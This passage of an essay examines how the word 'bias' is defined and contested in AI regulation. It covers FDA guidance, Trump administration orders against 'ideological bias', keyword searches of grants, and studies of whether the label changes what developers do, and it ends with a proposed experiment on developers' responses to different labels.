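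The draft also defined "bias" broadly, as a tendency to give systematically wrong results for all or some of the intended patients. Its examples of subgroups included healthcare settings and input devices as well as sex and age. By this definition, a program that does worse with one brand of scanner is biased, even if the gap affects every race equally. Lower accuracy on rare drugs could also count as bias if the FDA regulates the program as a device, but general chatbots that answer questions about drugs usually aren't sold as devices.

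Such guidance does not bind manufacturers, but they can learn from it what reviewers are likely to ask. Colorado's new law has special provisions for FDA-regulated devices, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Veterinary products get no comparable review.

### The federal campaign against "ideological bias"

The Trump administration also objects to bias in AI, but it usually means political bias. In early March 2025 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent a new agreement to outside partners of the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced AI. The agreement required them to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from their objectives, according to Biometric Update's *As Trump's AI deregulation, job cuts sink in, industry gets spooked*. This followed an order by Trump against "ideological bias" in AI, and Whitford (2025) wrote in *Trump's US AI priorities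 highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that it raised questions about how politics could shape NIST's research.

In July 2025 Trump issued another order, which set out "Unbiased AI Principles" for the language models that federal agencies buy. The principles require models to be truthful and politically neutral, so a vendor can promise an agency an "unbiased" model without comparing its error rates across groups.

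Trump's order cited a real example of the problem it was meant to solve: an image generator had changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and Vikings, because its developer had trained it to put diversity ahead of accuracy. In that case a fairness measure made a system less accurate, which has little to do with a recogniser that misunderstands a dialect.

The administration has used a similar argument against state laws. An order of December 2025, printed in the Federal Register (2025), stated that Colorado's 2024 law might force models to "produce false results" to avoid a "differential treatment or impact" on protected groups. The order directed the Commerce Department to list state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs", and to make states with such laws ineligible for some broadband funding. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when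 such laws conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. ZwillGen, a law firm, calls this a notable reversal, because the commission had previously warned companies that algorithmic bias could make them liable.

In the xAI case, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's equal protection guarantee because it required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity or redress past wrongs. The department also said the law distorted models' outputs, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026).

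The administration's argument about false results applies to some fairness metrics and some repairs, but not to measuring accuracy gaps. It is strongest against levelling down and against demographic parity, which even a perfectly accurate program can violate. But a developer who closes a dialect gap by transcribing the dialect correctly makes the output more truthful. Colorado's definition also covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact, a word missing from the order's quotation.

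One researcher who worked with the US AI Safety Institute told *Wired* in March 2025 that ignoring fairness could let programs discriminate by income or other traits without anyone checking. The UK also narrowed this work in February 2025, when it renamed its own AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that the institute would no longer focus on bias (Fortune, 2025).

### Keyword searches and renamed research

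Officials or campaigners who search for the word "bias" will find every technical sense of it. In March 2025 Alliance Defending Freedom (2025), a conservative legal group, asked for AI Safety Institute documents in which "bias" appeared in the same paragraph as "AI", "model" or "systems". Memos on a model's inductive bias or on the statistical bias of an estimate would match. This was a request for records, so it doesn't show that any such memo caused trouble for its author.

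In February 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that staff at the National Science Foundation (NSF) were checking grants against a list of words that included "bias" and "female". In April the NSF began to cancel awards that it said did not fit its priorities, including some on diversity and misinformation. It also said that research that benefited only subgroups defined by protected traits was not a priority. A proposal to improve speech recognition for Black Americans could conflict with that rule, while a proposal to make speech recognisers robust to rare speech patterns might not, even if both planned the same experiments.

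A technical word has caused confusion in at least one documented case. Senator Ted Cruz's staff published a list of more than 3,400 NSF grants that they accused of promoting diversity policies or left-wing ideas. ProPublica found that the list included a study of how mint plants evolved, apparently because its summary used "diversify" about plants and mentioned support for a female scientist. A search could plausibly catch a paper on inductive bias in the same way, but this case is not evidence that anyone has lost a grant that way.

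The best evidence that researchers rename their work comes from an earlier controversy, in 2003, when members of Congress questioned a group of federal health grants, many of them on sex or drug use. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) later surveyed 82 of the researchers who held these grants. About half said they now removed potentially controversial words from the titles and abstracts of their proposals, and about a quarter said they had dropped whole topics.

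Kempner's survey relied on self-reports, and health researchers may react differently from engineers. It still suggests that the effect goes beyond renaming. An engineer who replaces "dialect bias" with "robustness to speech variation" in a title may do the same work, although the new title makes it harder to find for anyone searching for research on discrimination. An engineer who stops studying dialect leaves the gap unmeasured.

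### Whether the word changes what developers do

Most of the evidence about developers concerns their incentives. *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (Madaio et al., 2022) reports interviews and workshops with 33 practitioners from ten teams at three technology companies about how they would compare performance between groups. The practitioners had trouble choosing metrics and groups and finding suitable data, and business pressures led them to put customers ahead of marginalised people. Changing the word would not directly solve these problems, though it might help someone argue for more time or money.

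Publicity can change what companies do. A 2018 audit called *Gender Shades* showed that face analysis programs from three named companies made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested the programs again and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Programs from two companies that the first audit had not named had error rates of 22.5% and 31.4% for the same group.

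This suggests that the audit made a difference, but not that the word "bias" did. The companies may have responded to the size of the gap, to the newspaper coverage or to being named in it. The first audit did not include the other two companies, so their programs may have been improving as well.

Langer and colleagues (2022) came closer to testing the effect of wording. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, they described decision-making systems to about 1,000 people, using different terms for the technology. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it. But the participants were members of the public, and the experiment did not vary the word used for a system's fault.

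None of these studies gave developers the same results under different labels. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. Recruit 1,200 people who build or evaluate AI systems, and give each a test report on one program. The program does worse on a dialect, a rare drug or a dog breed.
2. At random, call the difference a "bias", an "accuracy gap" or a "robustness failure". Keep the error rates and everything else the same.
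3. Give each person ten days of engineering time to divide between this problem and other known faults, and ask which further slices they would test.
4. Ask them to choose a model to release from three like A, B and C in the earlier X-ray example, where B had no gap but was no better for anyone.

With 400 people per label, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share who decide to investigate. The necessary number per label is roughly

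$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.5\times0.5+0.6\times0.4)}{0.1^2}\approx 384$$

Detecting the same effect separately for breeds, drugs and dialects would take nearly three times as many people.

If the word "bias" led people to spend more time on all three kinds of gap, that would support the inclusive view's claim that the word gets results. If it had that effect only for dialect gaps, evaluators would have little practical reason to use it for breed gaps. If it made people more likely to choose model B, using it would be harmful.

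People may behave differently in a survey than at work, so a large company should repeat the test in its own fault-tracking system. It could choose at random which newly discovered gaps to call bias, then record how long engineers take to fix each gap. It should also record each group's error rate before and after the fix, to detect any gap that was narrowed by making results worse for the better-served group.
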